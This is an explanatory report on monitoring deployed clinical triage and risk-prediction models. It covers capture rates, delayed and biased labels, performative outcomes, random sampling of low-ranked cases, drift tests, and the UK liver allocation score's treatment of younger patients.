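Even a near-perfect tau does little to guarantee that critical cases stay in the top k. *Comparison Patrols on Drifting Orders* (Alpay and Sarıoğlu, 2026) proves that if two rankings order D pairs differently, at most √D cases can have dropped out of the top k. For 24,000 pairs, that is 154 cases, more than the number of critical cases in the queue. For example, if the 90 captured cases had held the last 90 places in the top k and had swapped with the next 90 cases, the capture rate would have fallen from 90% to zero. Tau would still have been 0.9997,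 and the AUC would have fallen by only 0.008.

A proper test would probably detect the fall in AUC from 0.953 to 0.929, because the difference would be about three times its standard error even if the two figures came from different months. But 0.929 still looks excellent, so few managers would act on the drop.

### Evidence that the measures disagree in practice

*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) gives rules of thumb for judging a drop in AUC. A drop of less than 0.02 counts as stable, 0.02 to 0.05 as borderline, and anything larger as degraded. By these cutoffs, the update in the example is borderline, and the version that loses every captured case is stable.

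The protocol was meant for a different problem, in which a model still ranks cases well but its predicted probabilities become inaccurate. Shoeibi and colleagues trained three types of model on 134,804 loans from 2013 on the US platform LendingClub, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The ranking was no worse in 2016, and the AUC rose slightly for all three models, to between 0.62 and 0.66. But the share of borrowers who defaulted had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were wrong by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting all the predictions by one constant to match the new default rate reduced the error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points.

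The paper also reports that the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, got worse by about 0.048. This adds little, because the score depends on how common defaults are. A forecaster who gave every borrower the average risk would have scored 0.132 in 2013 and 0.179 in 2016, about the same deterioration.

A lender who sends every loan above a fixed predicted risk for review would therefore have sent too few, while one who reviews the riskiest tenth would have noticed little difference. The stable ranking deserves some caution, though. An AUC of about 0.65 is weak, so the ranking had little room to get worse. When Shoeibi and colleagues artificially changed the link between borrowers' data and defaults, their protocol responded clearly only to the largest change, and only for one type of model. They also couldn't establish why defaults had risen. The dataset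 leaves out loans that were still running, which may have distorted the 2016 figures.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) trained a malware detector on three months of files and tested it on the next eleven. The AUC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. The share of a month's malware that came from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18%. The detector caught 70% to 96% of malware from these families, compared with 97% to 99% from known families.

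Canale recommends monitoring a threshold's alert rate instead of the AUC. This helps when a model starts to raise too many false alarms, but it would not have helped the hospital department, whose flag rate moved by 0.2 percentage points, less than it varies by chance from month to month.

### Breaking the capture rate down by type

An overall detection rate can also hide poor performance on new malware families. If 18% of malware came from new families, and the detector caught 70% of that malware and 98% of the rest, the overall rate would still be 93%.

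In the hospital example, suppose 80 of the critical cases are large clots, 20 are small ones, and the 20 that slipped are the small ones. The capture rate for large clots stays at 87.5% after the update, while the rate for small clots falls from 100% to zero. Someone who saw only the overall rate fall to 70% might suspect a general decline and look for the wrong cause.

Cases are usually divided by subtype of the condition, by patient group, and by site or equipment, but the numbers in each group quickly become very small. If a subtype has five critical cases a month and the true capture rate is 90%, the model will miss two or more of them in about 8% of months, so roughly once a year the monthly figure will be 60% or lower by chance. If the department tracks ten such subtypes, at least one will look that bad in more than half of all months.

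Small groups can also hide a real problem. If the true rate for the subtype drops to 50%, the model will still catch at least four of the month's five cases about one month in five. Even if it catches all five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 48%. Pooling a year of data gives 60 cases, and catching 54 of them narrows the interval to about 80% to 95%, but a year is the full time between audits.

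The best compromise is probably to track a few groups chosen in advance for a reason, such as a subtype that the model handled badly in testing or a site with a new scanner. The report should give counts ("3 of 5") instead of percentages, with a running total over several months. With only 10 or so known misses a month, a clinician can also read through them all and look for useful leads, such as three missed small clots from the same scanner, long before there are enough cases for a reliable percentage.

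### A group that was ranked too low from the start

Comparisons over time, overall or by group, use the model's earlier performance as the standard, so if the model has always down-ranked one kind of case, the baseline includes that fault. Suppose the 10 critical cases at the 20% mark are all of one kind. In both the baseline month and a year later, their capture rate is 0% and the overall rate is 90%, so no comparison with the past raises an alarm.

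The UK's ranking of patients who need a liver transplant is a disputed example. Its statistical formula decides who is offered an organ rather than who is reviewed promptly, but the monitoring problem is the same. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has offered livers from donors who died of a brain injury to named patients across the country. These livers make up about half of the supply, according to the British Liver Trust, a charity. For most adults on the list, a liver goes first to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, which is the difference between the patient's predicted survival over five years with and without the transplant. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor.

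In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated who would have received livers under their score and compared the result with the real allocations under the old system. The simulation included only patients whose data had not been used to build the score.

The overall results since then look acceptable. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) compares each year of the scheme with the period before it. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adult patients died on the list or became too ill to stay on it within a year. That share has since ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

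Critics object to how the score treats younger patients. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), an early published critique, appeared in *The Lancet* five years after the scheme began. The AI Snake Oil newsletter article *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes the hepatologist Palak Trivedi, who told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 cannot score high enough for priority, however ill they are.

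The most informative evidence compares patients of different ages who are equally ill. Researchers applied the benefit score to the records of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, supplemented with synthetic data. UKELD is a standard British measure of liver disease severity that both critics and defenders of the formula can accept as independent of the benefit score.

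| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant (days) | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant (days) | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients scored almost twice as high, and nearly all of the difference came from the prediction that they would die sooner without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for the list, while many younger patients had to become severely ill first. The American and continental European systems that the researchers examined did not favour either age group.

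Whether this is a fault depends partly on whether younger patients with equally severe disease really survive so much longer without a transplant. If they do, the formula is correctly estimating what it was designed to estimate. The data are poor, because patients who receive a transplant leave the waiting list and nobody can observe how long they would have lived without it. The answer also depends on a value judgement, because a calculation that stops at five years leaves out the decades that a 30-year-old might gain. In the scheme's defence, deaths on the waiting list became equally common across age groups after 2018, which suggests that the old system had been failing older patients.

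The definition of a critical case matters most for monitoring, and it has to come from outside the model. If critical cases are those with a high benefit score, younger patients hardly ever qualify, and by definition the formula can't down-rank the cases that do. Defining critical cases by disease severity makes the gap for younger patients obvious on the first day.

Outcomes alone can also mislead, because staff compensate for the ranking. The national scheme excludes livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, and doctors at each centre choose who receives them. The patient charity PSC Support says in *NLOS*, its September 2025 statement, that this has been a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. These transplants help the patients, but they also make the score look better in the outcome figures.

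The scheme's monitors found other problems quickly. In September 2019, an untested change altered which patients appeared as candidates for a liver, but it lasted only eight days. The monitoring committee also looked at disease groups separately. After it raised concerns about the number of offers to patients with liver cancer, NHS Blood and Transplant's advisory group agreed in November 2019 to review their access. The age effect was harder to recognise because it was part of the design. The 2025 monitoring report shows that the age mix of transplant recipients differed significantly between periods, but such a shift could be the intended benefit or a fault.

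A hospital can check its triage model for this kind of standing fault by comparing the rank percentiles of different groups whose cases clinicians or an independent scale judged equally severe. It can also change one fact in a case, such as the patient's age, and rescore it. AI Snake Oil describes a patient who discovered the age effect through a public app that calculates the score, without access to the formula itself. Neither check requires a baseline period, so a hospital can do both before launch.

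The dispute over livers has led to an official review but, as far as the published record shows, no new formula yet. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for the calculation to be independently reviewed and clearly published, and for the weight it gives to age to be reconsidered. The review's draft report recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted factor, and that patients should be able to appeal. PSC Support welcomed this but complained that changes to the scheme agreed earlier had not been implemented after more than five years. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant was still examining what effect the recommendations would have, and its undated page *National Liver Offering Scheme* still describes the benefit score as the method in use.

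## Finding out which low-ranked cases were critical

To calculate its capture rate, a department has to find the critical cases that the model missed. In the running example, the software update raises their number from 10 to 30 and lowers the capture rate from 90% to 70%, but in practice the department would have to search for them among 9,000 cases that staff review last or never. Labels for such cases tend to arrive late, and some never arrive. If the label is a later event, such as a deterioration, prompt treatment can also prevent it and make a critical case look harmless.

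### Labels that arrive late

How long a label takes to arrive depends on the field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that banks learn about card fraud days or weeks later, when customers report charges they didn't make. Insurance claims can take months to years, and some clinical outcomes take years. On a radiology list, the label usually comes with the report, unless the radiologist misses the finding too.

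Staff review the top of the queue first, which adds a further delay, so the most important misses can be the last to appear in the data. In the English lung cancer trial by Woznitza and colleagues, patients typically waited longest for a cancer diagnosis when the AI and the radiologist had both called the X-ray normal.

This makes recent months look better than they were. Suppose that 30 days after a month ends, the department has labels for all the captured critical cases but only half of the down-ranked ones. Before the update, the capture rate is 90/95 = 94.7% at 30 days and 90% once all labels arrive. After the update, it is 70/85 = 82.4% at 30 days and 70% in the end. A manager who compares the new month's early figure with an old month's final one sees a drop of less than 8 percentage points instead of 20. Comparing both months at 30 days gives a drop of 12 points, which is still too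 small, but both figures are then missing labels for the same share of down-ranked critical cases.

Even the same-age comparison assumes that labels keep arriving at the same pace. Solozobov warns that estimates based on early labels become unreliable if people start reporting fraud faster or slower. The early labels may also over-represent the frauds that are easiest to spot.

Delayed labels do the most harm when a model declines slowly. In the earlier example, where the capture rate falls by one point a month, a three-month wait for labels can postpone the correction from month three to month six, which raises the number of extra missed cases from 6 to 21.

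Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated how delay affects an alarm. They built a statistical copy of a survey on mental health in the technology industry, with a classifier that predicts whether a respondent has sought treatment. Over 20 steps, they halved the strength of the link between treatment and how much a respondent's condition interferes with work, without changing the distribution of the inputs. Their alarm went off if precision, the share of flagged cases that are true positives, fell more than five percentage points below its starting value. They assumed 300 cases a day, so each step lasted about 1.7 days.

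With instant labels, the alarm first went off at step 6, around day 10. With labels a week late, it went off at step 10. With labels a month late, it didn't go off during the simulation, which lasted only about 33 days. By the end, a team with labels that late had seen just the first two steps of the decline. If the simulation had continued, the alarm would have gone off at about step 24.

The alarm at step 6 was also partly due to chance. Precision measured on a single batch of 500 cases typically varies by two or three points. The alarm did not sound at steps 7 to 9, then sounded at every step from 10 onwards.

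Precision also differs from the capture rate because it covers only flagged cases. Lafrance and colleagues also report recall, which is closer to the capture rate. Recall declined much later than precision, and an alarm with the same five-point margin would not have sounded until step 15, even with instant labels. In a decline like this one, false positives increase well before missed cases do.

While a team waits for labels, it can watch other signals, such as changes in the inputs or scores. Solozobov tested three such signals on a set of 590,540 online card transactions, training a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and checking the signals in five later 30-day windows. A combined score detected the change in all five windows when Solozobov added growing noise to the inputs, whether or not the labels also changed. It detected nothing in any window when Solozobov left the inputs alone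 and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, although the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

Neither result is surprising. The second test left the inputs and scores unchanged, so no signal based on them could have differed. In the tests with noise, the noise was strong enough to push one of the three signals to its worst possible value in the first window. The study also counted a change as detected if the combined score for a window differed from the score for the same window without the change, a comparison no real bank can make. The study does illustrate that label-free signals can miss concept drift entirely.

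### Labels that depend on rank

Some cases never get a label. For example, a bank that investigates only its top-ranked alerts learns about fraud in the others only if a customer complains. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias, and it arises whenever a test result influences who gets the definitive check.

Suppose the department confirms every captured critical case but only 20% of the down-ranked ones. Before the update, it confirms 90 captured cases and 2 down-ranked ones, so the capture rate appears to be 90/92 = 97.8%. After the update, it confirms 70 and 6, so the rate appears to be 70/76 = 92.1%. The true rate fell 20 points, from 90% to 70%, but the apparent rate fell less than 6 points and is still higher than the true rate was before the update. The table repeats the calculation for other percentages of down-ranked cases confirmed.

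| Share of down-ranked critical cases confirmed | Apparent capture rate before the update | Apparent capture rate after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 82.4% |
| 20% | 97.8% | 92.1% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 97.9% |

If the confirmed share stays constant, the number of known misses is more informative than the apparent capture rate, because it changes in proportion to the true number. Here, known misses triple from 2 to 6 as true misses triple from 10 to 30, although monthly counts this small vary a lot by chance.

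A changing share is worse. If the department cuts its follow-up clinic in the month of the update, the share drops from 20% to 5%, and the number of missed cases triples, the apparent capture rate still rises slightly, from 97.8% to 97.9%. If better follow-up instead raises the share from 20% to 50%, the apparent rate falls by three points even though the model hasn't changed.

Studies of thyroid nodules have the same problem. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of assessment methods, found that verification bias was the most frequent source of bias in the studies it covered. Pathologists generally confirmed a diagnosis only if surgeons had removed the nodule, and the studies left out nodules that doctors kept under observation. The review warns that this can overstate the sensitivity of ultrasound and needle biopsy, and that AI models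 tested on surgical patients probably perform better in those tests than they would in practice.

Radiology has an advantage here because somebody eventually reads every scan on the list, but the ranking can influence how they read it. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* cautions that a triage model can shift radiologists' attention away from the studies it doesn't flag. If they read those scans less carefully, they will miss more of the clots that the model missed, and the capture rate will look better than it is.

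### Outcomes that prompt review changes

A triage model for clots in the lung looks for a clot that is already there, so moving the scan up the queue doesn't change what the image shows. Other models predict an event, such as septic shock or an unplanned return to hospital. If staff act on the prediction and prevent the event, the record shows a patient who was flagged and stayed well, just as it would after a false alarm. Researchers call this performativity.

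Effective treatment makes the capture rate look lower than it is, the opposite of verification bias. Suppose a critical case is a patient who will deteriorate without prompt care, and prompt care prevents half of these deteriorations. If the model captures 90 of 100 critical patients, 45 of them still deteriorate, as do all 10 who were down-ranked, so the capture rate appears to be 45/55 = 82% instead of 90%. If a better treatment then prevents 80% of deteriorations, the apparent rate falls to 18/28 = 64%, even though the model is as good as before and fewer patients deteriorate.

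Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues there and at the FDA have studied how to monitor a model in this situation. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) starts with the idea of looking only at patients who received no extra treatment, since nobody altered their outcomes. These patients are mostly those the model scored as low-risk, so an AUC or error rate calculated on them alone is biased, and it can change simply because doctors start to trust the model more.

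Their solution is to monitor whether patients with a given score have the event as often as before. This comparison remains valid if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that the decision to treat is unrelated to the patient's underlying risk, after accounting for the score and other recorded facts. The second is that, if doctors also act on unrecorded facts, such as how ill a patient looks, this skews the results by the same amount over time. A constant skew cancels out in a before-and-after comparison, much as a constant confirmed share preserved the tripling of known misses.

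Feng and colleagues simulated what happens when the second assumption fails. In the worst case, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model got worse, and the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%. The researchers consider this unlikely because doctors would have to know exactly when the model had deteriorated.

They also simulated different levels of trust in the model among doctors. At the highest level, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. That much trust delayed detection considerably when the change mainly affected the highest-risk patients, because few of them remained untreated and available to the monitor. Trust made little difference when the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients equally. As possible remedies, the paper mentions training staff not to over-rely on the model and, where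 ethical, withholding its recommendations for some randomly chosen patients.

The same paper tried the method on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an anaesthetic. Patients counted as untreated if they had received fewer than two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring started in December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020, although the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. COVID-19 had altered which patients had surgery, and anaesthetists had also changed how they gave the drugs, so the alarm couldn't identify the cause. The monitor took about half a year to detect the change even though it was set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm, which is a generous limit.

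Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared several designs in a simulation. Their model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and doctors can respond by booking a follow-up appointment. The team could monitor:

- precision among flagged patients and its counterpart, the share of unflagged patients who stay out of hospital
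- the same two figures within groups of patients chosen in advance
- whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group

Each could use either ordinary records or data from a trial that assigns appointments partly at random, which makes six designs. For the first two measures, the monitor weights each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. Treated patients of a kind that is rarely treated therefore count for more, which makes up for the similar patients missing from the data. With ordinary records, the team has to estimate these probabilities in a separate study before monitoring starts.

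A seventh, naive design used the raw records without correction. It was the fastest when the model got worse for all patients, but partly because measured precision had already dropped when doctors began to act on the predictions, before the model got worse. In other scenarios, it was among the slowest. Of the corrected designs, the check for over-extreme risks was consistently the best at detecting change. Randomising patients helped only when the change affected those with a follow-up appointment, who were fewer in ordinary records. It slowed detection when the change affected patients without one.

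Feng and colleagues conclude that checking ordinary records for predicted risks that are too extreme is a reasonable choice for this model. The check requires neither a trial nor a preliminary study, but it assumes that doctors' decisions don't depend on unrecorded facts. It can also raise an alarm because the model was never well calibrated. Predicted risks can drift while the order of cases stays sound, so after an alarm, a department that sets its cutoff by capacity still has to check where the critical cases are in the queue.

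A simpler measure for these departments is the number of bad outcomes among cases ranked below the capacity line. This avoids much of the problem because prompt review changes outcomes only above the line. In the example, the count rises from 10 to 30 in 9,000 cases, or from 0.11% to 0.33%, however many deteriorations staff prevent above the line. The count also rises if critical cases become more common overall, so the department needs to know whether the whole queue has changed before attributing the rise to the model.

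### Linking cases to later outcomes

The most direct way to find critical cases that were down-ranked is to check what later happened to the low-ranked cases. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, says that linking AI predictions to later clinical events is resource-intensive but the best way to tell whether a tool delivers real value.

On the day the model ranks a case, the department has to save the case's identifier, score, place in the queue and model version, along with where the capacity line was that day, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these later. It then lists the events that would reveal a critical case and sets a period after the scan, such as 30 days, in which they count. For a clot in the lung, the events might be a later scan that shows one, a prescription for blood thinners, an emergency admission or a death.

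The search has to cover cases of every rank, or it will recreate the verification bias it is meant to remove. A clinician then reads the matches without seeing the scores and decides which cases met the written definition, since a patient can start blood thinners for many reasons. This method works best for severe conditions that few places treat. It misses patients who recover without help or go to another hospital, and a critical case that staff reviewed late but treated successfully may leave no later event.

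### Labels from written reports

In radiology, the easiest labels to get are already in the radiologists' reports. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that comparing the AI's results with these reports by hand was fairly common because it is relatively simple. Ten participants were not monitoring their AI, since many of their projects were still at an early validation stage.

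A language model can read 10,000 reports a month, which is more than anyone will read by hand. *Performance of an Open-Source Large Language Model in Extracting Information* tested an early open model, Vicuna, on reports of emergency brain MRI scans from a French hospital. Vicuna sorted the reports for patients with headaches into normal and abnormal with a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 98.9%, judged against radiologists' consensus. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are a conservative basis for planning.

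Even with accuracy this high, the capture rate would be useless if the department treated every extracted label as correct. Suppose the software recognises critical cases in the running example with the same accuracy. Among the 9,000 low-ranked reports, it correctly marks 9.6 of the 10 critical cases on average and wrongly marks 1.1% of the other 8,990, or about 99. Above the capacity line, it marks about 86 critical cases and 10 non-critical ones. The apparent capture rate is therefore 96/205 = 47%, although the true rate is 90%.

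Having a person check every report that the software marks as critical solves this. Below the line, that means reading about 109 reports a month instead of 9,000. Removing the false positives leaves about 86 captured and 10 down-ranked cases, which gives the correct capture rate of 90%. The software still misses 4% of the critical cases, but this doesn't affect the capture rate if it misses the same share above and below the line.

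To check that condition, somebody also has to read a random sample of the reports, including some that the software marked as harmless. *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* used a model based on Llama 3 to screen 9,622 German reports for brain abnormalities, and a doctor validated the screening by reviewing 471 randomly chosen reports without seeing the model's answers. *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports*, a Japanese study of brain bleeds and skull fractures, ran each combination of model and prompt three times. This is worth copying because a language model may give different answers to the same report.

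Radiology reports can show that a model ranked a clot too low, but only if the radiologist saw the clot. If both missed a finding, only a second look at the images or a later outcome can reveal it.

### Random review of low-ranked cases

The department can have an expert review a random sample of the low-ranked cases if nobody would otherwise look at them or if it doubts the first reading. Lawyers who use software to rank documents call this an elusion test. They sample the documents that the software set aside and count how many were relevant.

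*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes the same check for software that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist. UK law currently forbids this because a human has to sign off each report. If the law changed, hospitals would lose the quality checks that depend on a radiologist's report, so the paper suggests that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI classified as normal. According to the paper, seeing some normal X-rays would also help radiologists stay confident about what normal looks like.

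The paper gives no sample size, and finding no critical cases in a small sample doesn't rule out a low capture rate. Suppose the department reviews 300 of its 9,000 low-ranked cases and finds no critical ones. By a rule of thumb, the true share could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence, where n is the sample size. Here that is 1%, or about 90 critical cases in the 9,000. With 90 captured and 90 missed, the capture rate would be 50%. Finding no critical cases in a sample of 300 is the most likely result before the update, when there are 10 down-ranked critical cases, and it happens in more than a third of months after the update, when there are 30.

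A one-in-ten sample of 900 cases contains one critical case on average before the update and three after it. The department could raise an alarm whenever it finds three or more. If critical cases arrive at random, so the number found follows a Poisson distribution, this alarm would go off in 58% of months after the update and in 8% of months before it, or about one false alarm a year. The table compares this with other sample sizes, each with an alarm limit that keeps the false alarm rate below 10%.

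| Cases reviewed a month | Critical cases expected, before and after | Alarm limit | False alarms, share of months | Slide detected in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.3 and 1 | 2 | 4% | 26% |
| 900 | 1 and 3 | 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 1,800 | 2 and 6 | 5 | 5% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 3.3 and 10 | 7 | 5% | 87% |

If the problem persists, the chance of at least one alarm with 900 reviews a month is 82% after two months and 92% after three. But 900 reviews are almost as many as the 1,000 cases the department can handle promptly, and at 10 minutes each, they take 150 hours a month. Few departments could keep that up, so in radiology it is usually better to start with the reports.

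Random review requires far fewer X-rays if the finding is common. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 X-rays are abnormal, and the autonomous software catches 99% of these and correctly clears half of the normal ones. Its "normal" pile then contains 30 abnormal X-rays among 3,530. If its sensitivity falls to 97%, the pile contains 90 among 3,590. A monthly sample of 300 contains about 2.5 abnormal X-rays on average before the fall and 7.5 after it. An alarm set at six detects the change in 76% of months and gives a false alarm in about 5% of months before the fall. This check is manageable for the department, but many of the abnormalities it finds will be harmless. If only a few are critical, detecting a change in missed critical cases again requires the sample sizes in the table.

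The reviewer should not know how the model ranked a case, because someone who expects harmless cases is more likely to miss a faint clot. Mixing some high-ranked cases into the sample helps hide the ranking. If the department reviews the sample on the day of the scan instead of at the end of the month, it can also find any critical cases in time to treat them.

### Oversampling just below the line

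A simple random sample draws most of its cases from deep in the queue, where critical cases are usually rarest. In the running example, all the down-ranked critical cases are between the 10% and 25% marks, a band of 1,500 cases. Suppose the department still reviews 900 cases but takes 750 from this band, one in two, and only 150 from the 7,500 cases further down, one in 50. It can now expect to find 5 critical cases before the update and 15 after it. An alarm set at 10 critical cases detects the increase in 93% of months, compared with 58% for the simple random sample, and false alarms fall from 8% to 3%.

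The raw results no longer represent the whole queue. Five critical cases in 900 reviews would suggest 50 among the 9,000, and a capture rate of 90/140 = 64%. To correct this, the department weights each critical case by the inverse of its probability of being in the sample:

estimated number of down-ranked critical cases = Σ 1/πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the probability that case i entered the sample, and the sum runs over the critical cases found. A case from the band counts as 2 and a case from further down as 50. Five cases from the band therefore count as 10, which gives the correct capture rate of 90%.

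The estimate is unreliable if the critical cases are ranked somewhere unexpected. Suppose a new scanner produces images that the model scores very low, so that the 20 clots land at the 60% mark instead of 15%. At one review in 50, the sample will contain none of them in two months out of three. In those months the department finds about five critical cases in the band, as before, and estimates a capture rate of 70/80 = 88%. If it finds one of the 20, that case counts as 50, and the estimate drops to 70/130 = 54%. The estimated number of missed cases is right on average over many months, but the estimated capture rate in any single month is far from the true 70%.

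A more even split of reviews detects the original slide almost as well. With 600 reviews in the band and 300 below it, an alarm at eight critical cases in the band still detects the slide in 91% of months, with 5% false alarms. The deeper sample should have its own rule. If that part of the queue normally contains no critical cases, finding one is reason enough to investigate. With 300 reviews a month there, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 misplaced clots is 55% in the first month and 91% within three.

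The weights are valid only if the department samples cases at random with known probabilities. If a radiologist picks cases that look interesting, nobody can say how many others each one represents. Weighting also cannot correct for a part of the queue that had no chance of selection.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* suggests using scarce reviews differently, by labeling the cases where the model is least certain. One way to find them is to train several versions of the model and look for cases on which they disagree. The paper argues that models often perform worst on such cases, so labeling them should reveal a decline sooner. But the most dangerous down-ranked case may be one that every version confidently scores as harmless, and this method would rarely select it. Uncertain cases can be added to the sample as a separate group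 with a known selection probability, but they can't replace random reviews further down the queue.

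## Warning signs available before outcomes are known

A triage model's inputs and scores are available the day a case arrives, often long before its label. Statistical tests can compare them with a baseline, and other methods try to estimate the model's error rate from them. A department can also test the model on cases whose urgency is already known.

### Comparing new data with a baseline

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number per case, such as the score, between two periods. For every possible score s, it calculates the share of cases at or below s in each period, and its result is the largest difference between the two shares:

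D = max |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

With 10,000 cases in each month, a difference (D) above about 0.019 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The software update in the running example lowered the scores of 20 critical cases, which changes D by at most 20/10,000 = 0.002. Even if all 100 critical cases fell to the bottom of the queue, D would be about 0.01, and the test would usually not detect the change.

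Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the share of cases in each score bin, as PSI does, but measures how far each period is from the average of the two:

JS = ½ Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / mᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the current and baseline shares in bin i, and mᵢ is their average. Unlike PSI, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite when a bin is empty in one period. For small changes it is about an eighth of PSI, so, like PSI, it hardly changes when a few critical cases are misplaced.

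Both measures handle one variable at a time, which is impractical for an image with millions of pixels. A neural network can first condense each image into a list of a few hundred numbers, its representation. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares two groups of these lists:

MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

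If both groups come from the same source, images are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. To check whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software shuffles the images between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

All three comparisons assume that the baseline period was acceptable and typical. Most hospital lists differ between winter and summer even when the model has no fault. Testing many variables also produces false alarms. A department that tests 30 patient variables each month at the 5% level will average one or two a month.

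### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of these methods on a real and drastic change. It used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. The researchers used three methods to monitor a classifier that detects 14 findings, applying MMD to the image representations, the classifier's outputs, or both.

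From March 2020, COVID-19 made a previously uncommon pattern of lung changes common, while fewer patients came with other conditions. The researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving a month between the two. The AUC, averaged over the findings, stayed flat. The combined test detected both the start and the end of the first wave after a delay. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because each comparison needed at least a month of new images.

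The flat AUC doesn't prove that the classifier performed well. The classifier had no category for COVID-19, and its labels came from a program that searched the radiologists' reports for the same 14 findings. Averaging across findings can also hide a decline in performance on one of them. In further experiments, Kore and colleagues saw the largest changes in the figures for single findings, but those figures were also very noisy.

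Those experiments created changes of known size by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images from one patient group. The combined test detected the change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but detected it for patients over 65 only when they replaced 30%. Part of this gap comes from the groups' starting shares. A 5% replacement almost doubles the share of young patients, from 6% to 10.7%, while a 30% replacement raises the share of over-65s only from 62% to 73%. Starting shares can't be the whole explanation, because an increase in outpatients was harder to detect than an increase in inpatients, even though outpatients were rarer. Kore and colleagues warn that such tests may protect some groups of patients less well than others.

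The test's ability to detect a shift depended heavily on sample size. When the researchers increased the share of men, the test never gave a p-value below 0.1 with samples of 500 images, however large the increase. With 4,000 images, it reached significance once images of men replaced 40% of the sample. The department in the running example collects 4,000 cases in 12 days, but one with 1,000 cases a month would need four months, a third of the time between yearly audits.

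Kore and colleagues recommend drift tests mainly as a trigger for collecting labels, but the tests are also useful to a department that already reviews labelled samples with fixed quotas. Suppose a model captures 95% of critical cases in men and 75% in women, and men make up 90% of the critical cases in the department's sample because they used to make up 90% of its patients. The sample gives a capture rate of 93%. If half of the critical cases are now in women, the true rate is 85%, but the sample still gives 93% until somebody notices that the patients have changed.

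### Detectable changes that do no harm

An alarm from a drift test means that the data have changed, but the change may not affect the model. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that were certain to be harmless. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, which condense each image into a representation h of 1,024 numbers. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b to produce 18 scores:

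z = Wh + b

The representation h contains many more numbers than the scores computed from it, so many changes to h leave the scores unchanged. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to h has no effect, because W(h + δ) + b equals Wh + b. The researchers added such a change to the representations of all test images, at three strengths in each classifier. No score moved by more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. An MMD test on the representations raised an alarm for all six changes, while the same test on five of the logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities, raised no alarms.

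Badea and colleagues also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring, brightening or rotating them, because no real scanner would produce a change that cancels out so exactly. In a typical case, about 87% of the resulting change in the representation, measured by its squared size, had no effect on the five scores. The representation test raised an alarm in 97% of the combinations of classifier and alteration, and the logit test in 52%. With unaltered images, each test raised an alarm in one or two of 30 trials per classifier.

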